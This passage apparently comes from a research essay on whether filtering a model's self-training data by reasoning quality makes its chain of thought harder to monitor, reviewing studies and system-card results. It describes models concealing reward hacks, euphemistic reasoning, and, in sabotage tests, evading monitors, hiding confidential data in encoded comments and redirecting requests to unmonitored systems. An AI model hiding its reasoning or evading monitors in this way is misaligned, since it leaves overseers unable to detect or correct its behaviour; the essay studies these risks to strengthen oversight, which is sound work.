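With *N* = 10, this is 2.30 − 0.90, or about 1.4 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The expression comes from ranking runs by score. If *v* is a run's position in the ranking, from the lowest score (0) to the highest (1), the best of *N* runs has the probability density *Nv*ᴺ⁻¹. The proof in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gets the bound by evaluating an integral that involves this density.

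A divergence of 1.4 nats means selection makes a typical kept run about four times as likely as before. When the judge chooses among ten runs, none can become more than ten times as likely. Ferbach and colleagues likewise describe a small number of choices as a form of regularization.

Removing disclosures uses little of what the bound allows. Discarding only the verbalized hacks in the invented example, but all of them, would move the model by −log 0.84, or 0.17 nats, an eighth of the bound. Removing a statement that appears in one of every thousand runs would move it by about 0.001 nats. The bound limits how much of a model's output changes, but an overseer may depend on a very small part of that output.

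### Why a filter is usually gentler

Self-training usually has few rounds. DeepSeek-R1's recipe filters reasoning once before its main reinforcement learning and once after, and Zhou and colleagues ran three rounds of their loop. Reinforcement learning samples new runs at every step, often for hundreds of steps. Each step is small, so comparing the number of steps and rounds exaggerates the difference, but a developer who runs one round of self-training clearly applies less pressure than one who runs ten.

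This advantage disappears if a developer keeps repeating the selection, which can happen without anyone noticing. According to Redwood Research's review of OpenAI's grading mistake, OpenAI sometimes fine-tunes models on the outputs of earlier ones, which could pass on reasoning that is hard to monitor. If each generation trains on runs that a similar judge approved, every new model adds another round of selection.

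Stopping early doesn't prevent every kind of damage, either. When Baker and colleagues trained against their monitor, they saw only benefits early on. But when Anwar and colleagues penalized GPT-OSS-120B for long responses, more than half the loss in coverage and legibility on hard science questions came in the first 100 of 200 training steps. A filter that favors short reasoning might therefore do some harm from the first round.

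Filtering also involves less searching for outputs that the judge will score highly. The model writes its runs before the judge scores them and can't adapt to the scores until the next round. According to the formula, selection can only change how often a model writes things it already writes, so a silent hack that the model never produces has probability zero before and after the round. In reinforcement learning, the model writes new runs after every update and the judge scores those too, so the model can move step by step toward text that the original model would almost never have written.

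A developer reintroduces the search by sampling hundreds of attempts per problem until the judge approves one, or by using the same judge in every round. Rewriting rejected reasoning until it passes has a similar effect, because each rewrite is another try at finding text the judge approves. Real models also generalize from their training data. After fine-tuning on approved text, a model may write new kinds of text that the judge also approves, and the next round can select those.

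The judge may also change, for example if the developer retrains it on the latest approved runs. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, studied a related loop in which users' preferences gradually change because they see a model's outputs. When the model trained only on outputs users had chosen, the loop amplified the initial biases until one kind of output dominated. Adding enough reference data made the loop settle on the same outcome wherever it started.

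A reasoning filter could use passing runs from the original model that no judge has screened as reference data. In the invented example, if these runs make up half of each training set, the mix settles at about 13.5% hacks, of which just under two thirds are verbalized. The reference runs preserve the hacks along with much of the disclosure.

A filter also doesn't explicitly penalize the runs it drops. In reinforcement learning, a flagged run can earn −1, and training then pushes the model away from it. Le Roux and colleagues show that when the runs come from an earlier version of the model, the objective can improve without limit as the model makes a single bad run less and less likely, which eventually ruins the model. Fine-tuning only on kept runs is stable and keeps the model closer to the one that wrote them.

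Making the kept runs more likely makes the others less likely, because probabilities must sum to one. When the runs are newly sampled from the current model, rewards of 1 and 0 push the model in the same direction on average as rewards of +1 and −1. The lack of a penalty for discarded runs matters mainly when a developer trains for a long time on one batch.

This protection disappears if the developer uses rejected runs as negative examples, which is tempting because those runs cost money to generate. Le Roux and colleagues found that learning from both good and bad examples, with safeguards against instability, improved accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems and needed less data. Their negative examples were wrong answers. If a developer instead paired two runs with the same code but approved reasoning in one and rejected reasoning in the other, the model would learn only from the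 difference in reasoning. That would be much closer to Baker and colleagues' penalty than ordinary filtering is.

### How closely a real model follows its training data

The formula assumes a perfect fit, and the experiment by Wang and colleagues provides a rough check. Their reported accuracies with and without the leaked answer let us calculate how many of the model's correct answers on prompts with a leak were hacks.

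| Training data | Hacks among correct answers, mathematics | Hacks among correct answers, code |
|---|---|---|
| None (before fine-tuning) | 27% | 60% |
| Correct runs, selected at random | 30% | 71% |
| Correct runs, selected with TRACE | 26% | 77% |
| Correct runs, selected with GRIFT | 19% | 29% |

For mathematics, Wang and colleagues also report that 88% of the training runs selected by GRIFT and 71% of those selected by TRACE passed their test for honesty. If the model had fit these runs perfectly, hacks would have made up 12% of correct answers after GRIFT and 29% after TRACE, but the measured shares were 19% and 26%. The share changed by about half as much as predicted with GRIFT and stayed about the same with TRACE. The comparison is loose, since the runs came from training problems and the accuracies from test problems, but it suggests that the formula predicts the direction of the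 change correctly and overstates its speed.

The formula fits random selection on code less well. Choosing at random among passing runs should leave the share of hacks unchanged, but the share rose from 60% to 71%. However, the formula applies to each problem separately, and many of the kept runs may have come from problems that the model could pass only with the leak.

A filter that uses the wrong signal may leave a model more dependent on the hacks it was meant to remove, as seems to have happened with TRACE on code. The model trained on TRACE's selection was correct on 67.2% of prompts with a leak, compared with 54.6% after random selection. Wang and colleagues didn't test whether filtering made the models' reasoning harder for a monitor to read.

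### What the accidental grading can tell a developer

The grading mistakes at OpenAI and Anthropic involved weaker pressure on much larger models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the runs, and OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability. This finding should reassure developers only if OpenAI's checks could detect small effects.

According to Redwood Research, OpenAI's checks could have missed a meaningful effect. OpenAI found that a grader that saw the reasoning agreed with graders that didn't about as often as two graders that didn't see it, but had slightly different prompts, agreed with each other. The reviewer thinks those two could plausibly have disagreed 3% of the time, in which case the comparison couldn't rule out a 1% effect from seeing the reasoning. He guesses that the training run might have involved ten trillion tokens. A 1% effect on 1.5% of them would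 amount to 1.5 billion tokens of training on the reasoning.

In the reviewer's example of harm that the tests might miss, a model makes power-seeking statements in one of every thousand affected runs. That is about 15 runs in a million overall, although the reviewer gives 1.5 in ten thousand, apparently an arithmetic error. He adds that such a model would probably still reveal its reasoning when it tried to do something harmful, so the main loss would be early evidence that its goals were bad.

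The review depends partly on trust in OpenAI. OpenAI added answers to the reviewer's most important questions before publishing, but some of its claims still rest on evidence it did not share. The reviewer says the post would not convince a reader who assumed that OpenAI had selected its evidence to reassure people.

He also offers a rule of thumb for comparing pressures. If the reasoning affects the reward one ten-thousandth as much as everything else combined, then training on a given number of runs changes the reasoning about as much as training on a ten-thousandth as many runs with a reward that depends only on the reasoning. This linear relation is an assumption, though he knows of no strong evidence against it. A quality filter chooses among passing runs entirely or mostly by their reasoning. By the same rule, filtering 100,000 runs would put about as much pressure on the reasoning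 as training on a billion runs whose reward depends on it that weakly. The lack of a clear loss at OpenAI is therefore weak evidence about whether a deliberate filter is safe.

According to Redwood Research, Anthropic had more than one incident. Claude Mythos Preview shared its error with two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Opus 4.6 also had an earlier, separate error that affected fewer than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. The reward process also had access to Claude Opus 4's reasoning, apparently because Anthropic had not decided whether to prevent this.

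The account includes no measurements of monitorability before and after these incidents, so we can learn little from them about how much damage such pressure does. A comment on the post suggests comparing how well the models control their reasoning on exposed tasks and on software tasks, if the latter were unaffected. It quotes a statement that the exposure was limited to graphical interface use, office tasks and a small set of science and engineering environments.

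The incidents are stronger evidence that a developer can put pressure on reasoning without knowing it. Redwood Research recommends changing only the reasoning in a run and checking whether the reward changes. The same test would work for a self-training pipeline. If replacing the reasoning in a passing run affects whether the pipeline keeps that run, the pipeline is filtering on reasoning, perhaps through a judge that was only supposed to check the code.

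The reviewer of OpenAI's accidental grading of chains of thought thinks that inheriting reasoning from earlier models, or rewarding outputs in ways that also affect the reasoning, could easily matter more than such accidents. He warns activists and company staff against focusing too much on keeping training signals away from the chain of thought.

### Fine-tuning on rewritten reasoning

Fine-tuning can make a model harder to monitor even when nobody rewards concealment. In *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training*, Yong, Arnav and colleagues (2026) took correct reasoning on mathematics problems, had another model rewrite it in the voices of various personas, and fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b on the results. The training set had no examples of evading a monitor and no personas with bad intentions.

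The researchers then gave the model a main task, such as mathematics or coding, along with a hidden side task, and had a monitor read the chain of thought to detect the side task. Their score multiplies the share of completed side tasks the monitor caught by the share of ordinary runs it did not flag. The score fell from 0.94 for the original model to 0.68 for the fine-tuned one. If false alarms stayed near the 5% the researchers aimed for, the monitor caught about 99% of completed side tasks with the original model and about 72% with the fine-tuned one. The model had not been told to hide anything, and when the researchers added that instruction, the score fell to 0.22.

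The fine-tuned model was less monitorable than the original even at similar lengths, so its shorter writing did not explain the whole decline. In transcripts, it completed the side task without mentioning it. A second model, based on Kimi-K2.6, was supposed to filter email while secretly setting up automatic deletions. It created the deletions through a tool call but discussed only the main task in its reasoning, whereas the original model discussed the side task openly.

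Written reasoning was harder to suppress when the model needed it. On physics side tasks that required a chain of thought, the fine-tuned model scored 0.07 below the original, and 0.16 below on those it could solve without one. Competitive programming problems used as hidden side tasks also remained easy to detect. This gives some protection against complicated sabotage, but probably less against simple test hacks.

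The experiment shows that fine-tuning on the style of reasoning can change what a model discloses on quite different tasks, but not that filtering training data would do the same. The personas varied from one example to the next, so the model learned to adapt its reasoning to a requested style, whereas a filter would usually favor one style throughout. The rewrites also contained text that the model might never have produced, which allows a larger change than selecting among its own runs. They are closer to the annotators' corrections to DeepSeek-R1's cold-start data than to a filter.

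Prompting partly reversed the damage. When the researchers asked the fine-tuned model to state hidden objectives or outside influences, its score returned to about the original model's level on one set of tests and exceeded it on another. A developer could use such prompts when monitoring, although a model that follows such requests can also hide more when asked.

### When the monitor finds nothing

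A developer who filters on reasoning will probably see fewer alarms after each round, but this drop overstates the filter's success because the alarms detect the same kind of reasoning that the filter removes. In the invented example, the number of flagged runs falls by 98% over two rounds, while hacking falls by 68%.

Zhou and Tao (2026), in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, found a more extreme version of this in reinforcement learning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write short programs, with one visible test that it could pass by hardcoding the answer and hidden tests that detected hardcoding. The reward included a penalty from one of two monitors that estimated how early in its reasoning the model had settled on its final answer. They trained three models with each monitor, changing only the random seed.

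The typical monitor score at the end of training was zero for all six models, so the scores could not distinguish the three that hacked in 9% to 16% of their final runs from the three that hacked in 88% to 94%. The models that hacked most tended to open with generic planning text, which gave the monitors little to detect, and then hardcoded the answer.

Even the better models still hacked. Six training runs are enough to show that models with the same monitor reading can behave very differently, but not how often either outcome occurs. The monitors also measured the timing of a decision, not the quality of the prose, so a judge of reasoning quality might fail in a different way. Only the hidden tests revealed which models were cheating, so a developer who filters on reasoning also needs a separate measure of hacking that played no part in choosing the data.

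### The missing measurement

No published study appears to have filtered a model's own successful runs by reasoning quality, trained on the runs that passed, and measured monitorability before and after. The closest studies each include part of this design.

| Study | What the researchers did to the reasoning | How they trained | Whether they tested monitoring before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
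| Wang and colleagues | Selected correct runs by gradient or by how early the model could answer | Fine-tuning | No |
| Fu and colleagues | Screened it for disclosure after privately asking for explanations | Fine-tuning | Yes |
| Yong and colleagues | Rewrote it in different voices | Fine-tuning | Yes |
| Anwar and colleagues | Rewarded it for predicting the output | Reinforcement learning | Yes |

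The missing experiment could be small. Researchers could take one pool of passing code runs containing known hacks and train three copies of a model on equal numbers of runs: a random sample, runs that a readability judge approved, and runs without stated bad intent. They would count each model's hacks using tests that had no role in the selection, then measure what share of those hacks a monitor catches from the reasoning alone. With the invented rates above, 1,000 test runs after one round would contain about 80 hacks, enough to distinguish a model that verbalizes 31% of its hacks from one that verbalizes 80%. Repeating the round several times would show how quickly any loss builds up.

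Until someone runs that experiment, we can only estimate the effect from the formula and these partial tests. Filtering out reasoning that states bad intent very likely pushes in the same direction as including a monitor in the reward. A single round with a modest number of samples per problem probably pushes much less than the training that made Baker and colleagues' agent conceal its cheating. But a developer who repeats the rounds with the same judge and uses the rejected runs as negative examples has little reason to expect a weaker effect than that training had.

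## Whether unselected reasoning stays informative

A developer who doesn't filter on reasoning accepts worse training data so that overseers can learn from the reasoning. The case for doing this is weaker if the reasoning becomes less informative anyway, as seems to have happened with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a substantial decrease in CoT monitorability from earlier models, although the company is fairly confident that no significant training signal graded the reasoning directly.

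### Judging only the output

A judge can put pressure on reasoning it never reads. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* identifies two ways this happens in reinforcement learning. Suppose the reward *R*(*y*) depends only on the output *y*, and combines a reward for doing the task with a penalty for an output that looks bad. The training direction then has two parts:

E[*R*(*y*) ∇ log *p*(*r* | *x*)] + E[*R*(*y*) ∇ log *p*(*y* | *x*, *r*)]

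The term before the plus sign reinforces whatever reasoning tends to precede a rewarded output. If a model's reasoning mentions copying an answer from a file, its output is more likely to mention the file too and be penalized, so training favors reasoning that leaves the file out. The researchers call this conditional feedback spillover.

The term after the plus sign trains the output, given the reasoning. But the same parameters produce both, so a model that learns to leave something out of its outputs may also leave it out of its reasoning, an effect called parametric feedback spillover.

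The researchers propose a remedy for each. "Mind and face" uses one model to write the reasoning and another to write the output, so training the output can't change how the first model reasons. Reward targeting removes the penalty from the part of the update that trains the reasoning, leaving only the reward for doing the task.

They tested these remedies on three tasks and averaged each result over ten training runs. To see what happened to the reasoning, they also applied the output penalty's check to the chain of thought, but never used that measurement in training.

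| Task | What the penalty targeted in the output | Effect on the reasoning | With both remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzle in a computer terminal (Qwen3-8B) | Mentions of the script that checks the answer | Fewer mentions, though answers were nearly always correct | Mentions fully restored, with a high reward |
| Factoring a derivative (Qwen-14B) | The fully expanded derivative | The expansion disappeared | Most of it returned, with the same reward |
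| Question with a hint (Qwen3-4B) | Mentions of the hint | Far fewer mentions, though the model used the hint | Mentions restored, but the reward fell almost to zero |

In the terminal puzzle, the researchers randomized the answer and stored it in the checking script, so the model could reliably answer correctly only by reading that script. Its correct answers show that it kept reading the script, even as it mentioned doing so less. The same reasoning applies to the question with a hint, because the answer was random and only the hint revealed it.

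The derivative task is weaker evidence. A reader pointed out that the unwanted behavior in this task was writing the expansion, so a model that left the expansion out of its reasoning hadn't hidden anything. The researchers agreed that the task shows a large change in reasoning but not obfuscation.

The abstract describes the remedies as a Pareto improvement over regular training, meaning they improve monitorability or task performance without worsening the other. That holds for two of the three tasks. On the third, a question with a hint, each remedy alone kept the hint visible to the monitor but lowered the reward, and using both made the model almost useless at the task.

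These results don't directly count against a pure test gate, which has no penalty for looking bad, but they do count against adding a judge that reads the finished code and rejects anything that resembles a hack, as is common. Suppose the model states the trick in its reasoning for half the hacks in a pool of passing runs, and the code has a telltale comment in 80% of those hacks and 20% of the others. A judge that rejects code with such comments keeps 20% of the hacks with a stated trick and 80% of the rest. The share of remaining hacks with a stated trick falls from 50% to 20%, even though the judge saw no reasoning. The judge doesn't change the mix of reasoning that accompanies any given program, but it favors programs that tend to come with less candid reasoning.

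Hidden tests are safer than a judge that flags suspicious-looking code, because they check what the code does rather than how it looks. They remove a hack that fails them whether or not the model's reasoning mentioned it. A developer who wants to leave the reasoning unselected should therefore prefer stricter tests to such a judge.

Reward targeting suggests a way to use such a judge in self-training, though the researchers didn't test it there. When the judge rejects a passing run, the developer could mask the code and still train on the reasoning. This would stop the judge from choosing which reasoning the model learns, but it would also train the model to write plans for tricks. The perfect-labels experiment suggests that such plans can lead to more hacking, so masking only the code may do more harm than the spillover it prevents.

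The models in these experiments left out steps they didn't need to write down, or reported using one method when they had clearly used another. The researchers note that this is compatible with earlier findings that models don't seem to obfuscate reasoning they need for the task.

### Reasoning that continues after the answer is settled

If a model has already settled on an answer, the rest of its reasoning may have little effect on that answer, whatever the developer selects for. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, measured how often this happens in nine open models on seven benchmarks of mathematics, logic, planning and science.

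The researchers divided each chain of thought into steps and applied the logit lens at the end of each one. This technique takes the numbers inside the model partway through its computation and converts them into probabilities for the next word, as if the computation ended there. They counted the model as committed when the correct answer had a probability above 30%, and they checked whether that answer had appeared in the text by that step. A step counted as aligned if both or neither of these conditions held.

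On average, 61.9% of steps were aligned. Alignment depended more on the benchmark than on the model. On ProsQA, a planning benchmark, the models ranged from 4.4% to 36.5%. Llama 3.1 8B reached 91.4% on PrOntoQA, a test of symbolic logic. In one ProsQA example, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B had committed to its answer by the first step but kept writing as if it were still working out the problem.

The researchers then sorted 168,302 mismatches by type. In 58.0% of them, the commitment signal had already stabilized and barely moved while the text continued. In a closer look at 314 responses, the committed answer never changed during these steps. Replacing the text of such steps left the accuracy of the final answers essentially unchanged. This is stronger evidence that the text had little effect on the answers, because it doesn't depend on reading the model's internal state.

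The measure behind these figures covers only timing, so they don't show that 38% of the reasoning is false. It also tracks only the correct answer, so it can't detect when a model commits to a wrong one. A model could settle on a hack early and state it openly later in the text, which would still be useful to a monitor. None of the benchmarks involved writing code. The study also didn't compare models trained with and without pressure on their reasoning, so it can't show whether the mismatch comes from training.

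The settings where written reasoning improved accuracy most tended to have the lowest alignment. This might be because the early steps produce the accuracy gain and the later ones are padding. Even so, a reader can't assume that reasoning is a faithful record just because the model needed some of it.

Other tests have found that models leave out influences on their answers. Exame (2026), a Brazilian magazine, reports that in an April 2025 experiment, Anthropic gave models hints about test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. But an unmentioned hint can still shape the visible steps. According to the same article, Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava found that for some models, more than half of the explanations that had failed for omitting the hint passed other measures of faithfulness.

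Leaving the reasoning unselected preserves an imperfect source of information. But performative text also weakens the case for a quality filter, because much of what a judge grades in a whole chain of thought will have had little effect on the answer.

### From almost no control to 60.9%

In March 2026, there was good reason to think that models could do little to disguise their reasoning. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* tested CoT controllability by pairing more than 13,000 benchmark problems with instructions about the reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding a certain word. A model's score is the share of its chains of thought that comply. The then-current frontier models it tested scored between 0.1% and 15.4%.

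The failures didn't come from misunderstanding. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes how GPT-5.2 was supposed to avoid the word "XOR", noted that it had used it, and then did so four more times. The same models followed comparable instructions for their final output between 37.8% and 69.3% of the time. The highest chain-of-thought score in the full study was 36.1%, for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

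Training appeared to help by reducing controllability, which fell by more than a factor of ten in a small open model during reinforcement learning on mathematics. Longer reasoning also reduced it, while telling models that someone was monitoring them raised it slightly. OpenAI concluded that controllability was unlikely to be a major risk at the time, but warned that nobody knew why it was low or whether it would stay low.

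Chain-of-thought controllability has risen in newer OpenAI models. On chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, OpenAI measured it at 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking, 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9% for GPT-6 Astra. Comparing similar lengths matters because short reasoning is easier to control and newer models tend to write less. The increase appeared on all three sets of questions and all eight types of instruction in OpenAI's reported results. Astra's controllability also rose during reinforcement learning, contrary to the earlier pattern.

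Two examples show how different the instructions are. In one, Astra was asked a physics question and told to alternate uppercase and lowercase letters. It worked through the calculation in that style, and a monitor could still follow it. In the other, Astra was asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told to think about anything else. It wrote about sunlight on a desk and a ceramic mug, then answered correctly. A monitor could have learned nothing from that chain of thought, but the question mainly requires remembering a fact, so the model had little reasoning to hide.

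The second example fits OpenAI's observation that controllability rose as Astra became able to do more without writing any reasoning. A model that doesn't need the text to find the answer can use it for something else. OpenAI cites work by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, which suggests that the tasks a model can do without a chain of thought may have become about ten times longer.

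Following instructions about capital letters is only a proxy for deliberate concealment. As OpenAI acknowledged in March, the ideal test would use models that pursue misaligned goals on their own. A model could therefore score low and still not disclose a hack, or score high without trying to hide one.

### What monitors lost with GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI also measured monitorability more directly, using tasks where it could establish what the model had done. When the models were not told to evade the monitor, a monitor that read only the chain of thought did worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths. This was mainly because Astra wrote shorter reasoning, and sometimes almost none, so the evidence was often missing. Most of the gap closed when Astra wrote more, but it remained on two sets of tasks. In one, a patient's opinion influenced Astra's answers to health questions, while its reasoning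 gave a justification that sounded independent of that opinion.

The result most relevant to code comes from impossible programming tasks, which a model can complete only by working around a restriction. GPT-5.6 Sol tended to describe its workaround as bypassing the restriction, whereas Astra often described the same kind of workaround as ordinary modular design. OpenAI attributes most of the remaining gap on short reasoning to how the monitor distinguished hacks from acceptable code, and some of it to Astra's mildly euphemistic wording, which it doesn't consider necessarily deliberate. A filter against stated bad intent would be expected to produce this change in wording, but the change seems to have occurred without such a filter.

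Astra's actions, by contrast, were easier to read than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Some of that improvement was real, because Astra more often cited in its final answers what had influenced them. But some of it came from Astra being worse at hiding rather than more honest. In one sabotage task, the monitor caught Astra more often because it hid confidential figures in conspicuous encoded comments, while GPT-5.6 Sol used subtler methods. A monitor that saw everything still generally did worse with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol.

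OpenAI then told the models to evade monitoring. In one test, a model had to complete a real coding task in a copy of OpenAI's codebase and secretly carry out sabotage, such as disabling a monitor. Astra was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at evading monitors that were given only its reasoning, especially when it had step-by-step instructions for the sabotage. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* adds that some successful simulated attacks at the highest reasoning settings contained actions but no reasoning. A sensitive monitor built for the task caught almost every case when given both the actions and the reasoning.

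OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide the reasoning a task required inside unrelated text, so the risk may be mostly limited to misbehavior that a model can carry out without written reasoning. Many test hacks need no written reasoning, so a developer screening code runs could lose the chain of thought as a warning sooner than someone watching for elaborate sabotage.

Astra also misbehaved less than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on many measures. When OpenAI had both models continue 54,218 internal coding tasks in simulation, Astra received 34 flags for serious misalignment and Sol received 73. Part of the difference could be due to Astra's misbehavior being harder to detect, but the monitor could also read the actions, so the drop shouldn't be dismissed.

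### Looking for the cause

OpenAI is also quite confident that changes in architecture don't explain the rise in Astra's controllability. Together with the apparent absence of direct grading, this makes Astra the best available evidence that leaving reasoning unselected doesn't keep it informative. But OpenAI has not published a controlled comparison with an Astra trained on filtered reasoning, whose reasoning might have become even less informative.

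A later OpenAI study followed the company's models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. According to a summary in the business magazine Inc. Russia, newer models can more often solve hard problems without writing out the intermediate steps. The magazine attributes this loss of transparency to architecture, training methods and the wish to save computing, as well as greater capability. The role of architecture doesn't necessarily contradict the system card, because the card explained why one model's controllability rose, while the study looked at transparency over several generations.

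The same summary gives reason not to read too much into controllability, since in some tests models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitoring. This matters for interpreting GPT-6 Astra, which was both more controllable and more successful at evasion. The two may share a cause, such as the ability to work without text, and one doesn't necessarily cause the other.

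Computing cost could be the hardest cause to remove. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI had found that a relatively small model with long reasoning can sometimes match a stronger model with short reasoning. The smaller model is easier to monitor but needs more computing, so a developer serving millions of requests has a reason to choose the stronger model even if nobody grades the chain of thought.

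### Habits inherited from another model

Self-training data also reflect the habits of the model that wrote them, including what it tends to leave out. If that model usually describes workarounds as modular design, the model trained on its outputs will learn to do the same.

A test gate can't correct this, because selecting on code alone preserves whatever mix of reasoning the model already has, good or bad. In the invented example, one round with a reasoning filter reduced the share of hacks the model verbalized from 80% to 31%. If another developer trained a new model on every run from that model that passed the tests, the new model would also verbalize about 31% of its hacks, and the developer could truthfully claim never to have selected on reasoning.

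This matters most when the runs come from someone else's model. Marathoner trains on Kimi K3's runs, for example, so the effects of any pressure on Kimi K3's reasoning could have reached the trained model through the data. Reading the runs is not an adequate check, because a silent hack looks like an ordinary solution and a short chain of thought looks like a response to an easy problem. A developer needs to test the source model on tasks where cheating is known to occur before using its runs.

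There is some evidence that fine-tuning on another model's reasoning changes how a model's written reasoning relates to its answers, but not in a consistent direction. Li and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 models of three sizes with versions distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

| Model size | Steps aligned, Qwen2.5 | Steps aligned, after distillation |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 72.4% | 71.9% |
| 14 billion parameters | 50.1% | 55.7% |
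| 32 billion parameters | 66.3% | 55.7% |

In the largest model, distillation reduced the share of mismatches in which the text continued after the model had committed to an answer, but increased the share in which the text and the internal signal contradicted each other. These results concern timing rather than concealment. Yong and colleagues' experiment is more relevant to concealment, because fine-tuning on rewritten reasoning made the model disclose less. Neither experiment traced a specific habit of concealment from one model to its successor, so this kind of inheritance is plausible but has not been measured directly.

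### When the reasoning misled the monitor

Baker and colleagues' monitor caught far more hacks when it could read the chain of thought, but in a more recent test, a monitor missed more violations when it had the full reasoning. According to Exame, AISI had GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, review records of GPT-6 Astra in a security simulation. GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19% of the records that contained a violation when it saw the actions without the full reasoning, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning.

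A loss of this size would be a serious problem for anyone relying on the chain of thought, but the result needs more support. Exame reports that OpenAI's system card for the newer model gives neither the number of records nor an explanation. If there were only a few dozen records, the exact percentages would mean little. The article also doesn't give the false alarm rate. If the monitor raised far fewer false alarms after reading the reasoning, it may have become less likely to flag records overall, rather than worse at telling violations from ordinary work.

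One possible explanation is that the reasoning made the behavior look innocent. OpenAI describes a case in its own sabotage test in which GPT-6 Astra redirected a request to an unmonitored system, presented the change as a permitted test alongside genuine work, and went undetected by a specialized monitor that saw everything. Another is that related models share blind spots, a risk AISI raised. Exame reports that OpenAI had temporarily asked AISI to process the full reasoning only with OpenAI's models, and that AISI said this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

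AISI's findings on the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, were different. Forkast, a trade publication, reports that monitors reading only the model's actions were significantly less reliable than those reading its reasoning. In 76% of the cases where the model continued an act of sabotage, it reasoned about the sabotage without disclosing it to the user.

Even if the 51% figure holds up, it is more a reason to change how overseers use the reasoning than to ignore it. They can have the monitor check each run twice, once on the actions alone and once with the reasoning included, and investigate if either check flags the run. In AISI's simulation, this would have missed at most the 19% that the actions-only check missed, though with more false alarms. A developer who adds reasoning to a monitor's input without testing both versions could make oversight worse.

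The trend has also continued past GPT-6 Astra. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that the newer Astra is better at evading CoT monitoring in some tests. He expects such monitoring to soon have little value in the cases that matter most, if it doesn't already, but accepts that monitors can still catch some sabotage when they also have access to the model's actions.

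### Whether a weakening instrument deserves more protection

A reasoning filter, like a monitor, depends on the chain of thought revealing problems in a run. As chains of thought reveal less, the filter finds fewer of the runs it is supposed to remove. This weakens the case for giving up on protecting the chain of thought and filtering it for whatever improves the training data.

To see the size of this effect in the invented example, suppose the share of hacks the model verbalizes has fallen from 80% to 40% for other reasons before any filtering. The filter keeps the same share of each kind of run as before, and the monitor catches every verbalized hack and no silent ones. The figures are per 1,000 runs.

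| Hacks verbalized before filtering | Reasoning filter | All hacks | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | None | 200 | 160 | 40 |
| 80% | One round | 80 | 25 | 55 |
| 40% | None | 200 | 80 | 120 |
| 40% | One round | 162 | 11 | 151 |

When the model is candid, the filter removes 120 hacks per thousand runs, but the monitor misses 15 more than it would without the filter. After candor declines from other causes, the filter removes only 38 hacks, and the monitor misses 31 more. The decline makes abstaining from filtering less valuable, since the monitor catches 80 hacks instead of 160, but it weakens the case for filtering even more. A filter that also reads the actions would do better.

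Leaving the reasoning unselected while it is declining also makes the cause easier to find. OpenAI could look for other explanations of Astra's behavior because it was fairly sure it had not graded the reasoning. If it had also filtered several generations of training data on reasoning quality, that filtering would have been another likely cause, and hard to separate from the rest. Monitoring also matters most before a developer knows whether a model is aligned. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that during training, the company relies more on monitoring and on isolating the model.

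The argument for protection is still limited, because leaving the chain of thought unselected doesn't address short reasoning, inherited habits or pressure from judges of the output. If those are the main causes of uninformative reasoning, a developer who wants informative reasoning has to use longer chains of thought or train for disclosure, as in the mutual-information experiments. This moves the argument toward the middle position. The responses OpenAI is investigating include training that encourages monitorability without rewarding obfuscation, and monitors that read a model's activations. OpenAI also says it won't accept further loss of monitoring beyond a limit, which the system card doesn't specify, unless it has new ways to show that a model's good behavior generalizes.

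## What leaving the reasoning unselected costs, and other ways to get good data

If chains of thought are becoming less informative anyway, the drawbacks of protecting them are harder to justify. A developer who filters only by test results trains the model on some bad reasoning and may end up with a weaker model. The developer also has to decide what to do with raw reasoning that users shouldn't see.

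Wang and colleagues' comparison comes closest to measuring what a developer loses by leaving the reasoning unselected. Choosing correct runs with the gradient filter instead of at random raised accuracy by about five to seven points. A developer gives up gains of this size when the tests have a large loophole and a working filter is available. Selecting runs with a judge that reads the reasoning would probably raise accuracy less.

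Leaving the reasoning unpenalized also appears to sacrifice little capability in reinforcement learning. OpenAI found that penalizing suspicious reasoning could improve capabilities, but it called the improvement small and doubted that it justified losing an effective way to monitor the model. It also acknowledged that unrestricted reasoning may violate misuse policies and so be unfit to show to users. For example, a model might write out dangerous details while deciding to refuse a request. A company that wants to display its model's reasoning therefore has a commercial motive to clean it up.

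### The monitorability tax

Researchers use the term "monitorability tax" for two different losses that come from keeping a model's reasoning monitorable. Baker and colleagues use it to mean that a developer who doesn't train against the chain of thought ends up with a model that is less capable or more expensive to use.

OpenAI uses the same term for running a smaller model that reasons for longer. To study this, it pretrained a family of models with compute spanning two orders of magnitude, then trained each with reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks. It ran the models at several levels of reasoning effort and compared the monitorability of those that did equally well on three benchmarks. In general, a smaller model that reasoned at length was easier to monitor than a larger one that reasoned briefly. A larger model does more computation per token, so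 more of its reasoning can happen outside the text.

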